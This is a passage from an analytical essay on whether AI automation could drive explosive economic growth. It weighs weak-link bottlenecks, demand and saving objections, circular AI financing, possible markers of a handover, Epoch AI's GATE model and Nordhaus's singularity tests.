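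Jones concludes that faster growth "requires the vast majority of the weak links to be automated away". One example in the slides is self-driving cars, which completed a desert race in 2005. More than 20 years later, people still do most of the driving.

### Growiec and co-authors on full automation

A separate line of work reaches a similar conclusion by dividing inputs differently. *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) starts from the idea that all output comes from physical action that somebody or something directs. Production needs both hardware to perform the action and software to direct it. Hardware includes muscles, machines and chips, while software includes human thought as well as computer programs.

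As long as some essential thinking requires people, human thought and computer programs complement each other, and the scarcer one limits output. When AI can do all of it, the two become substitutes, and growth depends on how fast hardware accumulates. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) put that growth at 20–30% a year, which is the historical pace of improvement in computing and about ten times the usual growth of the world economy. They find that an acceleration this large requires full automation, because people would be too slow if they kept making the key decisions.

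Full automation in this sense requires only that no essential task depends on a person. People could still do other tasks, and AI needn't be a perfect replacement for them. In the standard production formula, machines can sustain growth by themselves once the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is somewhat above one.

Growiec and Prettner's result isn't really independent support for Jones and Tonetti, because both results follow from assuming that essential tasks can't replace each other. Their requirement applies to a lasting tenfold acceleration. A temporary burst could still happen while output rises toward its ceiling, as in the example with 90% automation.

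### How fast people would have to hand over tasks

Davidson and colleagues reply that a bottleneck needn't stop the acceleration if people keep handing over tasks quickly enough. In the formula, the gain from extra AI labour stays the same if x falls in proportion to (C/L)^(1 − t). With t at 0.5, the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks has to fall about 3.2-fold for each tenfold rise in C/L. To hold the gain at the 0.45% in the earlier table, the tasks left to people would have to shrink like this:

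| AI labour, as a multiple of human labour | Share of tasks left to people |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.4% |
| 10,000 | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11% |

For acceleration to continue forever, the share must eventually fall below any fixed minimum, though it never has to reach zero. This reply therefore depends on full automation in the limit to explain endless acceleration, but not to explain a few decades of it.

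For automation to keep up with AI labour that tripled every year, people would have to hand over about 40% of their remaining tasks annually, compared with 1.7% in Jones and Tonetti's history of private business. At that historical pace, automation could keep up only with AI labour that grew about 3.5% a year faster than the human workforce. The comparison is loose because the number of tasks depends on how finely somebody divides the work. But Jones and Tonetti's model already lets automation speed up as machines improve, so they haven't overlooked this possibility and disagree only about the speed.

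Erdil and Besiroglu think slow automation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Automation would take many decades only if the hardest tasks needed vastly more training compute than the first automated tasks to noticeably affect the economy. The largest plausible gap they find in detailed forecasts is about ten orders of magnitude. If compute grew fourfold and software efficiency tripled each year, developers would close that gap in a little over nine years.

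But if weak links keep the wider economy growing slowly, customers' budgets will grow slowly too, and the revenue loop can't keep quadrupling compute. With constant training compute and the same efficiency gains, closing the gap would take 21 years, which is much longer but still far faster than Jones and Tonetti's slow path.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers and executives to weak links. Bayesian Investor traces almost all of the disagreement with Jones to when robots will match a typical person at general work. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep caring for dementia patients, rewiring old buildings and running kindergartens for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth,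 and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

This is more a forecast about robots than an objection to the model, and it extrapolates from rapid progress on cognitive tests to physical work. If the robots arrive when forecast, the elasticity between human and machine tasks no longer matters. Bayesian Investor also argues that some jobs could remain human without slowing growth, because expanding industry doesn't require them. This argument assumes full automation only of the industries that reproduce machines, as in Binder's self-sufficient group. Total output could still grow slowly, however, if people spent most of their income on the remaining human services.

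### Automation that feeds on data

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) derive the speed of automation instead of assuming it. In their model, doing a task produces data that make machines better at it. A machine takes over a task once it is cheaper than a worker, so the boundary between machine tasks and human tasks moves as data accumulate. Workers also produce data when they do a task, which helps machines replace them.

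In the model, weak links help automation rather than slow it. When tasks can't replace each other, firms can't put all their machines into what machines already do well. They have to keep doing the other tasks too, which yields the data for automating them. When tasks are easy substitutes, firms may concentrate their machines on a few data-rich ones, and automation can stop partway unless data from one task also help with others.

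With a fixed stock of machines, the human share of tasks shrinks more and more slowly. If it fell in inverse proportion to time, for example, it might halve in ten years, again after another 20, and again after another 40. AI labour that grew exponentially would soon be growing faster than the human share was shrinking. But when people can invest output in more machines, Farboodi and colleagues find that growth explodes in finite time. This holds even if tasks are poor substitutes, extra data bring steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. More machines produce more output and therefore more data, and the data never become outdated.

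Full automation is a result of this model rather than a starting assumption, but it depends heavily on assuming that machines, given enough data, become good enough at any task. In the model, people keep some tasks only because machines still cost too much. Tasks that the law reserves for people, or that customers want a person to do, would never be automated, and any essential one would restore the ceiling on growth.

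### Land, energy and materials

Even if AI could do every human task, it would still need land, energy and minerals. Trammell and Korinek's strongest growth results leave these out. Growiec and Prettner say that energy supply, the electricity grid, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation could slow growth, but they assume that investment will overcome them.

A simple calculation shows how much a fixed resource might matter. Suppose that AI workers and machines earn 90% of all income and the owners of natural resources earn 10%, and that these shares stay constant. Doubling the workers and machines then multiplies output by 2^0.9, or about 1.87. In the earlier formula for returns to scale, d is 0.9, so the growth rate falls as output rises. An economy that starts at 25% a year, leaving wear aside, would slow as follows:

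| Output, as a multiple of the start | Growth rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% |

In theory, a fixed factor with a 10% share ends constant growth, but it takes a long time to slow growth much, and better technology could more than make up for it. In Jones's condition, natural resources replace people as the input that doesn't accumulate, so p rises only to 0.9 instead of one. With Bloom and colleagues' estimate for research, the loop gain is 10 × 1/3, or about 3.3, and growth still accelerates.

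Assuming that the shares stay constant means assuming an elasticity of substitution of one between resources and everything else. If the elasticity were 0.5, resources would limit output as the last human tasks do. Output could then rise at most tenfold until new technology reduced the resources needed, and at 0.3 it could rise only 2.7-fold. Technology has reduced the need for resources enough in the past for land's share of income to fall in rich countries as farming shrank. But this happened over centuries, in economies growing by at most a few per cent a year.

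Very fast growth would soon reach even distant limits. The world uses roughly 20 terawatts of energy, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Energy use would take about 440 years to reach that level if it grew by 2% a year, but only about 39 years if it grew by 25% a year.

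## Who would buy the output of an automated economy

Human tasks, land and energy limit how much an automated economy can make. Some people think it would make more than it could sell before it reached those limits. An AI developer can't earn more than its customers' budgets allow, and if AI did all the work, most of those customers would lose their wages.

A single AI developer can sell only as much as its customers' budgets allow. The economy as a whole has no outside customers whose budgets could run out. Every sale is somebody's income, so if AI doubles output and all of it sells, total income doubles too. But that income may go to robot owners instead of former workers, and the owners may not want to spend it. The economy therefore escapes the developer's demand limit only if the people who receive the income spend it.

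### Fewer wages, fewer customers

The strongest form of the objection is that automation reduces both consumption and investment. Firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper. The workers used to spend nearly all their wages, while the owners who gain from the change already have most of what they want, so total consumption falls. Investment falls too, because nobody builds a new factory to make goods that existing factories can't sell, and the people who would have built it lose their income. Every firm may foresee this, but none can prevent it by keeping its own staff.

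Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, build a formal model of that last step. They write that, at the limit, firms automate their way to "boundless productivity and zero demand". In their illustrative example, a worker costs $100, and AI does the same work for $30. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and a worker who loses a job recovers 30% of the lost wage from other work or benefits. Each replacement then saves the firm $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales. But if the industry has 100 firms, the firm that replaced the worker loses only 35 cents of those sales.

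Each further task is harder to hand over to AI than the last, so a firm stops automating when the added cost of handing over a task reaches about $70. The firms would make more profit if they all stopped at $35, which in the model would halve the amount of automation. If AI cost $80 instead and handing over tasks were free, every firm would replace its whole workforce, and all of them would be worse off than if none had. More competition increases the excess automation, since each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A universal basic income would raise sales but wouldn't change any firm's decision. Of the six policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare, only a tax on automation fully eliminates the excess.

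The model is good evidence that firms can automate faster than is good for them, but much weaker evidence that an automated economy would run out of buyers. Its firms always sell everything they make, because the price falls until they do, so automation lowers profits but not production. The model also covers only one industry in one period and leaves out investment. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, and the money that firms pay for AI doesn't come back as sales either. In an extension, owners spend some of their profits, and with the $30 AI worker, the problem disappears if they spend half.

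Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that modeling a single industry understates the danger, since in a real economy layoffs in one industry cut sales in all the others. That is true of workers' spending, but the whole economy also includes spending by firms' owners and AI suppliers, which the model leaves out. When AI replaces a $100 wage, $70 goes to the firm's owners and $30 to the AI supplier. If workers used to spend everything they earned and recover 30% of their lost income, their spending falls by $70. Total spending falls only if the owners and suppliers spend less than a combined $70 of their new $100 on consumption and new machines.

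### Machines are purchases too

In growth theory, people either consume output or invest it, and buying a power plant counts as demand just as buying a loaf of bread does.

In a hypothetical automated economy, machines and AI workers worth 200 produce 100 a year, and a tenth of them wear out each year. At first, people consume 80 and invest 20, which only replaces what wears out, so the economy doesn't grow. Then wages fall, and consumption drops by ten percentage points a year until it reaches 40% of output, while owners invest the rest.

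| Year | Output | Consumption | Investment | Consumption as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 2 | 105 | 63 | 42 | 60% |
| 4 | 133 | 53 | 80 | 40% |
| 7 | 230 | 92 | 138 | 40% |
| 10 | 397 | 159 | 238 | 40% |

All output is sold every year. The first four years would be a slump for a baker, because consumption falls by a third, but purchases of machines rise by more. From the fourth year, output grows by 20% a year. By the seventh year, people consume more than they did at the start, although consumption is a much smaller share of output. Robots that only build more robots therefore serve a purpose, because their owners are postponing consumption and the machines eventually provide more of it.

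The table doesn't show who consumes the output. Former workers could be much poorer in year 10 even though total consumption has doubled. But a falling labour share needn't mean falling wages. If output rises tenfold while workers' share of it drops from 60% to 12%, total wages double. Trammell and Korinek find that wages can rise quickly after automation if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people. Wages can also fall, for instance if better robots draw equipment away from human workers.

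But the growth theorists' reply relies on models that assume what is in dispute. The Solow equation adds whatever people don't consume to the stock of machines, and has no term for unsold goods or uninvested savings. The example makes the same assumption when its owners "invest the rest". It shows that consumption can halve as a share of output while the economy grows, but not that owners would buy the machines.

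### When people save more than firms want to invest

In the short run, firms might not invest everything that people save. Suppose people in an economy with an income of 100 decide to save 30% of it instead of 20%, but firms are worried about weak sales and still want to invest only 20. Consumption and investment now add up to 90, so goods worth 10 go unsold. Firms cut production, incomes fall, and people save less because they earn less. The decline stops when income reaches about 67, because 30% of 67 is 20, the amount firms invest. Output is then a third lower, even though the economy can still produce as much as before.

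Two responses usually interrupt this process much earlier. Unused savings push interest rates down, which makes new factories cheaper to finance, and governments and central banks can support spending. In growth models, these responses in effect always work, but in practice they can fail for years if interest rates are already near zero or if firms are too frightened to build whatever the interest rate. A sudden wave of layoffs could therefore cause a deep slump even in an economy that was likely to grow quickly later.

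According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, AI investment had supported world growth and might be helping to push up real interest rates, as one would expect when firms want to invest more than people want to save. Similarly, in the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026), better AI makes firms want more capital, which raises the return on it. But AI had barely affected most people's wages by late 2026, so interest rates from that time are poor evidence about an economy in which wages have collapsed.

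A badly timed loss of confidence might do lasting harm. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which AI capital shifts income to owners who save a lot, and their saving lowers interest rates enough to sustain a much larger stock of capital. In the model, the economy can stay in that state, and workers earn higher wages in it. But it gets there only if investors overvalue shares for long enough to pay for building the capital. If their optimism ends after that, share prices fall but the machines remain, whereas if it ends too early, the economy goes back to where it started.

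### Who would reinvest, and why

Other economists worry that an automated economy would save too little. This is nearly the opposite of the demand objection, which holds only if people save more than firms want to invest, so both problems can't occur at the same time.

Edhan and Hellman call it "breakaway" when the savings of machine and AI owners are enough to pay for further automation. Suppose output is 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. Workers save 10% of their income, or 6, and owners save 40%, or 16. If further automation costs 20 a year, it can't continue without the workers' savings. Once automation has moved another 20 of income from workers to owners, the owners save 24 and can pay for it alone. Even if output fell to 90 in the process, the owners' 60% share would be 54, and they would save 21.6, which is still enough. Breakaway can therefore happen while people still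 do many of the tasks and before automation has made the economy any richer.

In this kind of model, giving workers a larger share of income slows growth. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) includes a case in which new human jobs bring the labour share back to about 60%, compared with about 40% without them. This change only lowers output, because workers spend more of what they earn and less is left to invest. If the demand objection were right, and customers rather than savings were scarce, the same change would raise output by helping firms sell their goods.

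Automation can also make an economy poorer when there is no shortage of buyers. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models households that differ in skill and wealth, with prices that adjust until all goods sell. In one scenario, automation mostly hurts low-skilled workers and makes it harder for them to retrain, few households own a share of the gains, and existing machines become obsolete faster. Consumption and the stock of machines both end up lower than without automation. With larger productivity gains, broader ownership and less obsolescence, both end up higher. From a rough reading of American data, Bayraktar places the current economy near the boundary between these scenarios. But the bad scenario is a deliberate stress test that raises the yearly wear on machines from 6% to about 18%, which would shrink the stock of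 machines in almost any model.

Would owners keep reinvesting once they were very rich? Trammell and Korinek answer with a standard formula for people who plan their spending over time:

growth of consumption = (r − i)/n

Here r is the yearly return on investment, i is the rate at which people discount the future, and n measures how strongly they prefer to spread their consumption evenly over time. In the following table, i is 2%, r is constant, and all income goes to the owners of machines and AI workers.

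| n | Growth at a 10% return | Growth at a 25% return | Growth at a 50% return | Share of income reinvested at a 50% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 23% | 48% | 96% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.5% | 24% | 48% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.6% | 9.6% | 19% |

A higher return leads to faster growth in every row. If technology keeps raising the return, the growth rate keeps rising too. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so the saving rate may fall for a while, but Trammell and Korinek show that it can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. The exception is if n rises without limit as people get richer, which would mean they lost almost all interest in waiting for more.

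I find this fairly convincing as an answer to the worry that people would stop saving. It doesn't answer the demand objection, because it takes the return on investment as given, and a factory earns no return if it can't sell its output.

Saving also depends on who the owners are. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mostly off capital currently save more than people who live off wages, so moving income from wages to capital should raise saving. But in some models, retirees own most of the capital and are spending it down. People may also want wealth for reasons other than consumption. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households expect that the wealthy will control more of the future AI labour. They compete for that control by saving more, even as the extra saving reduces the income from each machine. A few very rich owners might keep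 saving for this reason long after they had run out of things to buy for themselves.

### Things people want from other people

Buyers might also turn down AI's products. Chess programs play far better than any person, but Erdil and Besiroglu point out that people watch chess tournaments partly to see humans play. Korinek, in work that Trammell and Korinek cite, suggests that the same may be true of childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. If enough of what people want has to come from other people, this preference would hold growth back just as tasks that AI can't do would.

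Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how far output could rise before this limit stopped it. They use the formula behind the earlier ceilings on effective labour, but apply it to what people want instead of what machines can do.

| Share of tasks that people want only from people | Maximum rise in output, elasticity 0.71 | Maximum rise in output, elasticity 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36,000-fold | 89-fold |
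| 10% | 3,200-fold | 32-fold |
| 25% | 128-fold | 8-fold |

They consider 5% to 10% realistic, with an elasticity of about 0.7, and conclude that this preference is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, which they define as more than 30% a year. Even the eightfold rise in the bottom corner would allow almost eight years of growth at 30% a year. The 5% to 10% range is their judgement, not a measurement, but the conclusion would hold even if that range were fairly far off.

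This preference also works against the demand objection. When AI goods are abundant and can't replace human ones, most spending shifts to the human ones, and so does most income. In the earlier example where AI does 90% of tasks, people would earn about 55% of all labour income when AI labour was 100 times human labour, and more than 90% when it was 1,000 times. So if people insisted on human-made goods strongly enough to stall growth, there would be plenty of well-paid workers to buy things. (This assumes that displaced workers can do the jobs that remain, and many might not be able to.)

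Industry could grow fast while demand for human work holds steady. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can fully reproduce themselves, but people and machines both contribute to consumer goods. If the number of machines grows by 25% a year and machines account for a third of the value of consumer goods, consumption grows by about 8% a year, and workers continue to receive two-thirds of consumer spending. They set this case aside because it depends on an elasticity of exactly one.

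Erdil and Besiroglu add that chip production, energy use and military strength could grow explosively even if human tastes held back measured output. They also suggest that AI systems might one day own property and buy things for themselves. These AI systems would be new customers with no attachment to human-made goods, but allowing them to own property would require a large change in the law. The rest of the case for the economy-wide loop doesn't depend on this possibility.

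### Circular financing

In the economy-wide loop, automated firms would do much of their business with each other. AI companies already do a good deal of business with each other, which is easy to confuse with trade between automated firms.

In circular financing, a supplier funds its own customer. For example, a chip maker might pay $10 billion for shares in an AI developer, which then spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker gets its money back and reports $10 billion in sales. In effect, it has traded chips that may have cost it $4 billion to make for shares whose value depends on the developer's later earnings. Broadcom's guarantee on part of Anthropic's chip debt is a milder form of circular financing.

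Both companies' accounts record who paid whom, but not who did the work. The $10 billion would circulate the same way whether people or robots made the chips, and even if the chips sat unused in a warehouse. In a closed loop of real production, such as Binder's self-sufficient group of industries, each round would leave more machines than the last. Such a loop could run without any circular financing if every firm paid from its earnings. Circular financing can also grow very quickly while people still make nearly everything, as they did in 2026.

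The arrangement can be sound. Suppliers have long lent money to their customers, and the chip maker will do well if the developer later sells enough to outsiders. In that case, circular financing is another advance on future sales and is part of the revenue loop. If the outside sales don't come, the chip maker loses both a customer and the value of its shares in the developer at the same time.

This kind of connection worried the Bank of England in November 2026. It described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one part of the financial system was increasingly likely to spread to others. Much of the money also comes from outside these circular arrangements. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of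 AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Buyers of these bonds are lending savings from an economy in which people still do most of the work.

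## How to tell when one loop has taken over from the other

In late 2026, people still did most of the work that paid for AI, so the revenue loop was clearly larger than the economy-wide loop. It is less clear what would have to change for that to reverse. Several signs could mark the reversal, and some could appear a decade before others.

### When customers' budgets start to depend on AI

The two loops connect once AI raises customers' output enough to make their budgets grow. Until then, a developer can do almost nothing to change those budgets.

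Suppose each dollar that customers spend on AI adds $3 to what they produce. If they spend a thousandth of their budgets on AI, the added output accounts for 0.3% of those budgets, and a mild recession would affect them far more. If they spend a tenth, the added output accounts for 30%. At a sixth, it accounts for half, and beyond that point the developer depends more on output that AI made possible than on what its customers would have produced anyway.

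AI's contribution rises smoothly in this example, so there is no single moment when one loop takes over from the other. How abrupt the change would feel depends on how fast customers shift their spending to AI. If AI's share of their budgets tripled every year, its contribution would go from 5% to 50% in about two years. If the share grew by 20% a year, this would take almost 13 years.

The $3 figure is invented, and the true one is hard to find because people and AI work together. If a programmer and a coding agent write a program that neither could have written alone, there is no obvious way to divide its value between them. So it makes sense to look for outward signs instead.

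### Four possible markers

Four signs are worth comparing:

- Demand: AI-run production buys more than half of all new compute.
- Labour cost: wages make up only a small part, say a tenth, of what the next unit of compute costs, including wages at every supplier.
- Threshold: AI does enough of the work in production and research to meet the condition for superexponential growth.
- Growth: the growth rate of world output keeps rising, by more than ordinary fluctuations can explain.

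Demand is the measure closest to the definition of the handover, but the result depends on whose purchases are counted. AI developers already use a great deal of compute for research, and AI agents do a growing share of it. But customers and investors pay for that research, mostly with money that comes from human work, so counting it as AI-run production would date the handover years too early. An automated copper mine's purchases should count, even if its copper ends up in somebody's car, because AI did the work that earned the mine its money.

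Labour cost includes wages paid throughout the supply chain. Suppose a rack of AI chips sells for $100,000. The company that assembles it pays $15,000 in wages and $40,000 for parts, and keeps the other $45,000 to cover its equipment and profit. If half of what it pays for parts eventually goes to workers at its suppliers, wages account for $35,000, or 35% of the price. If a free robot did all the assembly and the price fell by the $15,000 saved, wages would still account for about 24% of the price.

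The labor needed to make the next unit also depends on spare capacity. A chip factory may need few extra staff to make one more chip, but once it is running at full capacity, the next chip requires another factory, which people have to build.

A price increase can also lower the wage share without any automation. If a shortage doubled the price of the rack and all the extra money went to profit, the wage share would fall from 35% to 17.5%.

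The economy could cross the threshold early without anyone noticing, because the threshold depends on how strong the feedback is, not on how fast the economy is growing. To tell whether it had been crossed, economists would need to know how much of the work AI does in production and in several kinds of research, and how strongly research responds to extra effort.

Growth is the easiest to observe, but it takes a long time to interpret. Suppose growth typically varies by 1.5 percentage points around its trend from year to year. The table shows how long it would take for a steady rise in the trend to be twice its standard error, a common test for telling a real change from noise.

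| Yearly rise in the trend growth rate | Years needed to detect it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 23 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 8 |
| 1 percentage point | 5 |

Building data centres can also raise growth for a while, because construction counts as output. If spending on AI infrastructure went from 1% to 2% of world output in a year, it could raise growth by up to a percentage point, provided it didn't displace other spending. This would happen even if the data centres later turned out to be useless.

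One way to choose between the markers is to imagine that all human-run firms stopped buying AI. Compute could then keep growing only if automated firms could both pay for it and make it, so demand and labour cost together are the best test of a handover.

The threshold and growth criteria test whether growth is accelerating, not whether one loop has taken over from the other. An economy could meet both while people still ran most firms. It could also complete the changeover and meet neither for long, because if robots built robots with fixed technology, the growth rate would rise during the changeover and then stay constant.

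### One invented timeline

This invented timeline assumes that AI takes over work at the same pace in production and in every kind of research. The threshold column uses Davidson and colleagues' coefficients. Growth is superexponential when the number in that column is above one. The other figures are made up.

| Year | Share of work AI does | Threshold condition | World growth | Share of new compute that AI-run production buys | Wages in the cost of the next unit of compute |
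|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.15 | 3% | 1% | 50% |
| 6 | 14% | 1.05 | 3.3% | 8% | 44% |
| 10 | 30% | 2.3 | 4.5% | 25% | 33% |
| 12 | 42% | 3.2 | 6.5% | 38% | 26% |
| 14 | 56% | 4.2 | 9% | 52% | 18% |
| 17 | 78% | 5.9 | 16% | 80% | 8% |

The economy crosses the threshold in year 6, when growth is still within its usual range and human-run firms buy more than 90% of new compute. If growth varies from year to year as much as it did before, statisticians could be fairly sure around year 12 that it was rising. AI-run production becomes the main buyer of compute in year 14, and wages fall below a tenth of the cost of compute in year 17. Two economists who agree on all these facts could therefore date the handover 11 years apart if they use different criteria.

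Labour cost could also be the early sign and growth the late one, if mines, power stations, machine builders and chip factories automated first, as in Binder's self-sufficient group of industries. Wages would then almost vanish from the cost of compute while people still did most of the world's work. If the group began at 1% of world output and doubled every 20 months, it would at first raise world growth only from 3% to about 3.5%. After roughly five years, it would raise growth to 6%.

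Weak links could stretch either timeline over many decades. On Jones and Tonetti's slower path, growth in 2075 is only half a percentage point higher than it is today, so the growth marker might not appear this century.

### How GATE joins investment, automation and output

None of these timelines explains how much people would choose to invest along the way. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, try to calculate it. GATE is Epoch AI's model of the world economy during automation, and anyone can run it online with their own assumptions. Each round works like this:

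1. The economy spends part of its output on chips and on research that improves chips and AI software. This increases effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better software.
2. Some of the effective compute trains new models. Each tenfold increase in the largest training run lets AI do the same additional share of tasks, until it can do all of them. If full automation takes 100,000 times as much training compute as the first newly automated tasks, each tenfold increase covers a fifth of the tasks people did at the start.
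3. The rest of the compute runs AI workers on the tasks that AI can do.
4. People, AI workers and machines together produce output, and the economy invests part of it in the next round.

With the model's default settings, output is

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

T is the combined amount of work that people and AI do, K is the stock of machines, and A is the level of non-AI technology, which stays constant. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, which makes the remaining human tasks a much weaker bottleneck than Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 would. Machines cost more when the economy adds them quickly, so adding as many in one year as it already has would mean paying one and a half times the usual price for them.

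An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and the various kinds of investment to maximize the total benefit from consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner has perfect foresight, so it knows exactly how much compute full automation will take, while real investors have to guess.

### Why spending can run ahead of automation

The planner's foresight leads to enormous early investment. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of the model, reports that global spending on compute can exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level when the announcement was published. Most of this spending comes before AI produces much of value. Growth later reaches roughly 6% to 60% a year, or 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3%.

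Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, almost a quarter of world output. They reason that workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could take over much of that work. If AI could do all of it at little cost, six months of that work would be worth about $25 trillion, so it could make sense to spend a great deal to reach full automation slightly sooner.

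Growth in the model also speeds up well before AI can do every task. It can exceed 20% a year once AI has taken over 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year somewhere between 50% and 70%.

Potlogea and Ho don't believe all of this. The default run has growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. They therefore tested a more cautious version with three changes:

- Research pays off less for the planner, because other firms get some of the benefit.
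- Investors think there is an even chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks.
- Workers who lose their tasks to AI can't move to other tasks.

Even with all three changes, growth is 12% a year when AI has taken over 40% of tasks and exceeds 30% around full automation. But modelled investment is still far too high. The changes to research and to investors' beliefs reduce AI's starting share of world output from 24% to about 15%, but actual capital expenditure on AI was only approaching 1% in 2026.

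Potlogea and Ho take the gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but they admit that investors may see flaws in the model that they have missed. Such flaws seem at least as likely an explanation. GATE assumes that AI without a body can replace people in every task, so nobody in the model has to pay for robots. Real investors have to consider the cost of robots and whether AI can do the work at all. Because the model misses current investment by a factor of 15 or more, it is weak evidence about how fast an economy would grow later.

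The results around full automation need particular care. Growth in GATE eventually levels off after AI has taken over all tasks, much as it does in Erdil and Besiroglu's model with fixed technology. The *GATE* paper lists this plateau among the predictions that still need testing in a model where research also improves other technology. Such a model would often produce hyperbolic growth, which GATE's planner can't handle because future consumption would be unlimited. The plateau therefore comes from a simplification and is no reason to expect growth to stop accelerating. Epoch AI also warns in its documentation that the calculation can fail for some settings, and calls the model's numerical predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable" than its general patterns.

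Two outside reviewers found different problems. One of them, the economist Ben Golub, objects in a review published by Epoch AI that GATE fixes how well people and AI complement each other. This could change a lot. An AI system might begin by doing routine work that makes an experienced employee more valuable, and later supervise or replace that employee. Golub also finds it misleading to say that the economy accumulates AI workers, since it accumulates chips and software, and people switch copies of the software on and off as needed.

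In the other review, on Epoch AI's site, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the model's forecasts are too conservative. Greenblatt doubts that GATE lets AI speed up chip factory construction, and calls some of its assumptions "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance". Even the model's fast scenario, at the 95th percentile, was much slower than Greenblatt's median expectation.

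Golub's objection could move the results in either direction. Greenblatt's objection is directly relevant to labour cost, because AI that could build chip factories would remove people from the step that most limits how fast compute can grow.

GATE is useful for dating the handover because its planner controls the whole economy's output from the start, so the model has no customers and no revenue loop. In the default run, the planner gives almost a quarter of world output to AI while people still do nearly all the work. An economy could therefore spend ten times as much on AI as the real one did in 2026 without meeting any of the four markers.

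Heavy spending is evidence of what investors expect. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, and forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. In their model, the planned spending makes sense if a boom raises productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7. Inferring the firms' beliefs from their spending assumes that they are trying to maximise their value, and those beliefs could be wrong. Investors in railways and fibre-optic networks also spent heavily, and they expected more customers than they got.

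### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, Nordhaus (2021) proposed tests for signs of acceleration in ordinary statistics and concluded that the singularity was not near.

In the theory behind the tests, growth speeds up if the elasticity of substitution between information technology and other inputs is above one, because rapidly improving computers then make up a growing share of the economy's inputs.

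A simulation in Nordhaus's 2017 draft of the paper shows how slowly this might start. It assumes that the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth looks unremarkable for decades and then goes off the chart after about 70 years.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the tests every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12. The table compares the results in the draft with the Stanford ratings of 1 July 2026.

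| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, 2017 draft | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous | Left out |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Negative | Left out |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Positive | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
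| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Left out |

Nordhaus also used the two positive signs to estimate when the economy would reach the singularity, which the draft defines as growth above 20% a year. In the simulation, growth reaches that rate when about 80% of income goes to capital. Capital's share had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that pace it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. The estimate based on information technology's share of the capital stock was later still.

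These dates deserve less weight than the tests themselves. Nordhaus extended the past trend in a straight line, but in the simulation the change speeds up. If the real trend does the same, his dates for the singularity are too late. The trend also might have nothing to do with AI, since some economists attribute much of the rise in capital's share to housing and measurement errors.

The Stanford update has a similar weakness. The researchers estimate how much each indicator usually varies and compare its recent values with its 2010 level. A value counts as strong evidence if it is higher than 95% of the values they would expect with no further trend. An indicator that has kept rising since 2010 can therefore earn the top rating. Both "strong" indicators continue a historical upward trend, as the researchers note, and much of that rise happened before ChatGPT existed.

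Nordhaus expected the capital stock to grow faster than output as the singularity approached. The Stanford researchers think that might happen at first, while firms install machines that can't yet replace many workers. Later, each machine should produce more over time, and capital should fall relative to output. A single measurement of the ratio of capital to output could therefore support opposite conclusions.

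The Stanford researchers rated six of their 12 indicators neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong. They saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Only the rating for real interest rates had changed from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's earlier ratings, going from neutral to mild.

### Productivity and the labour share in 2026

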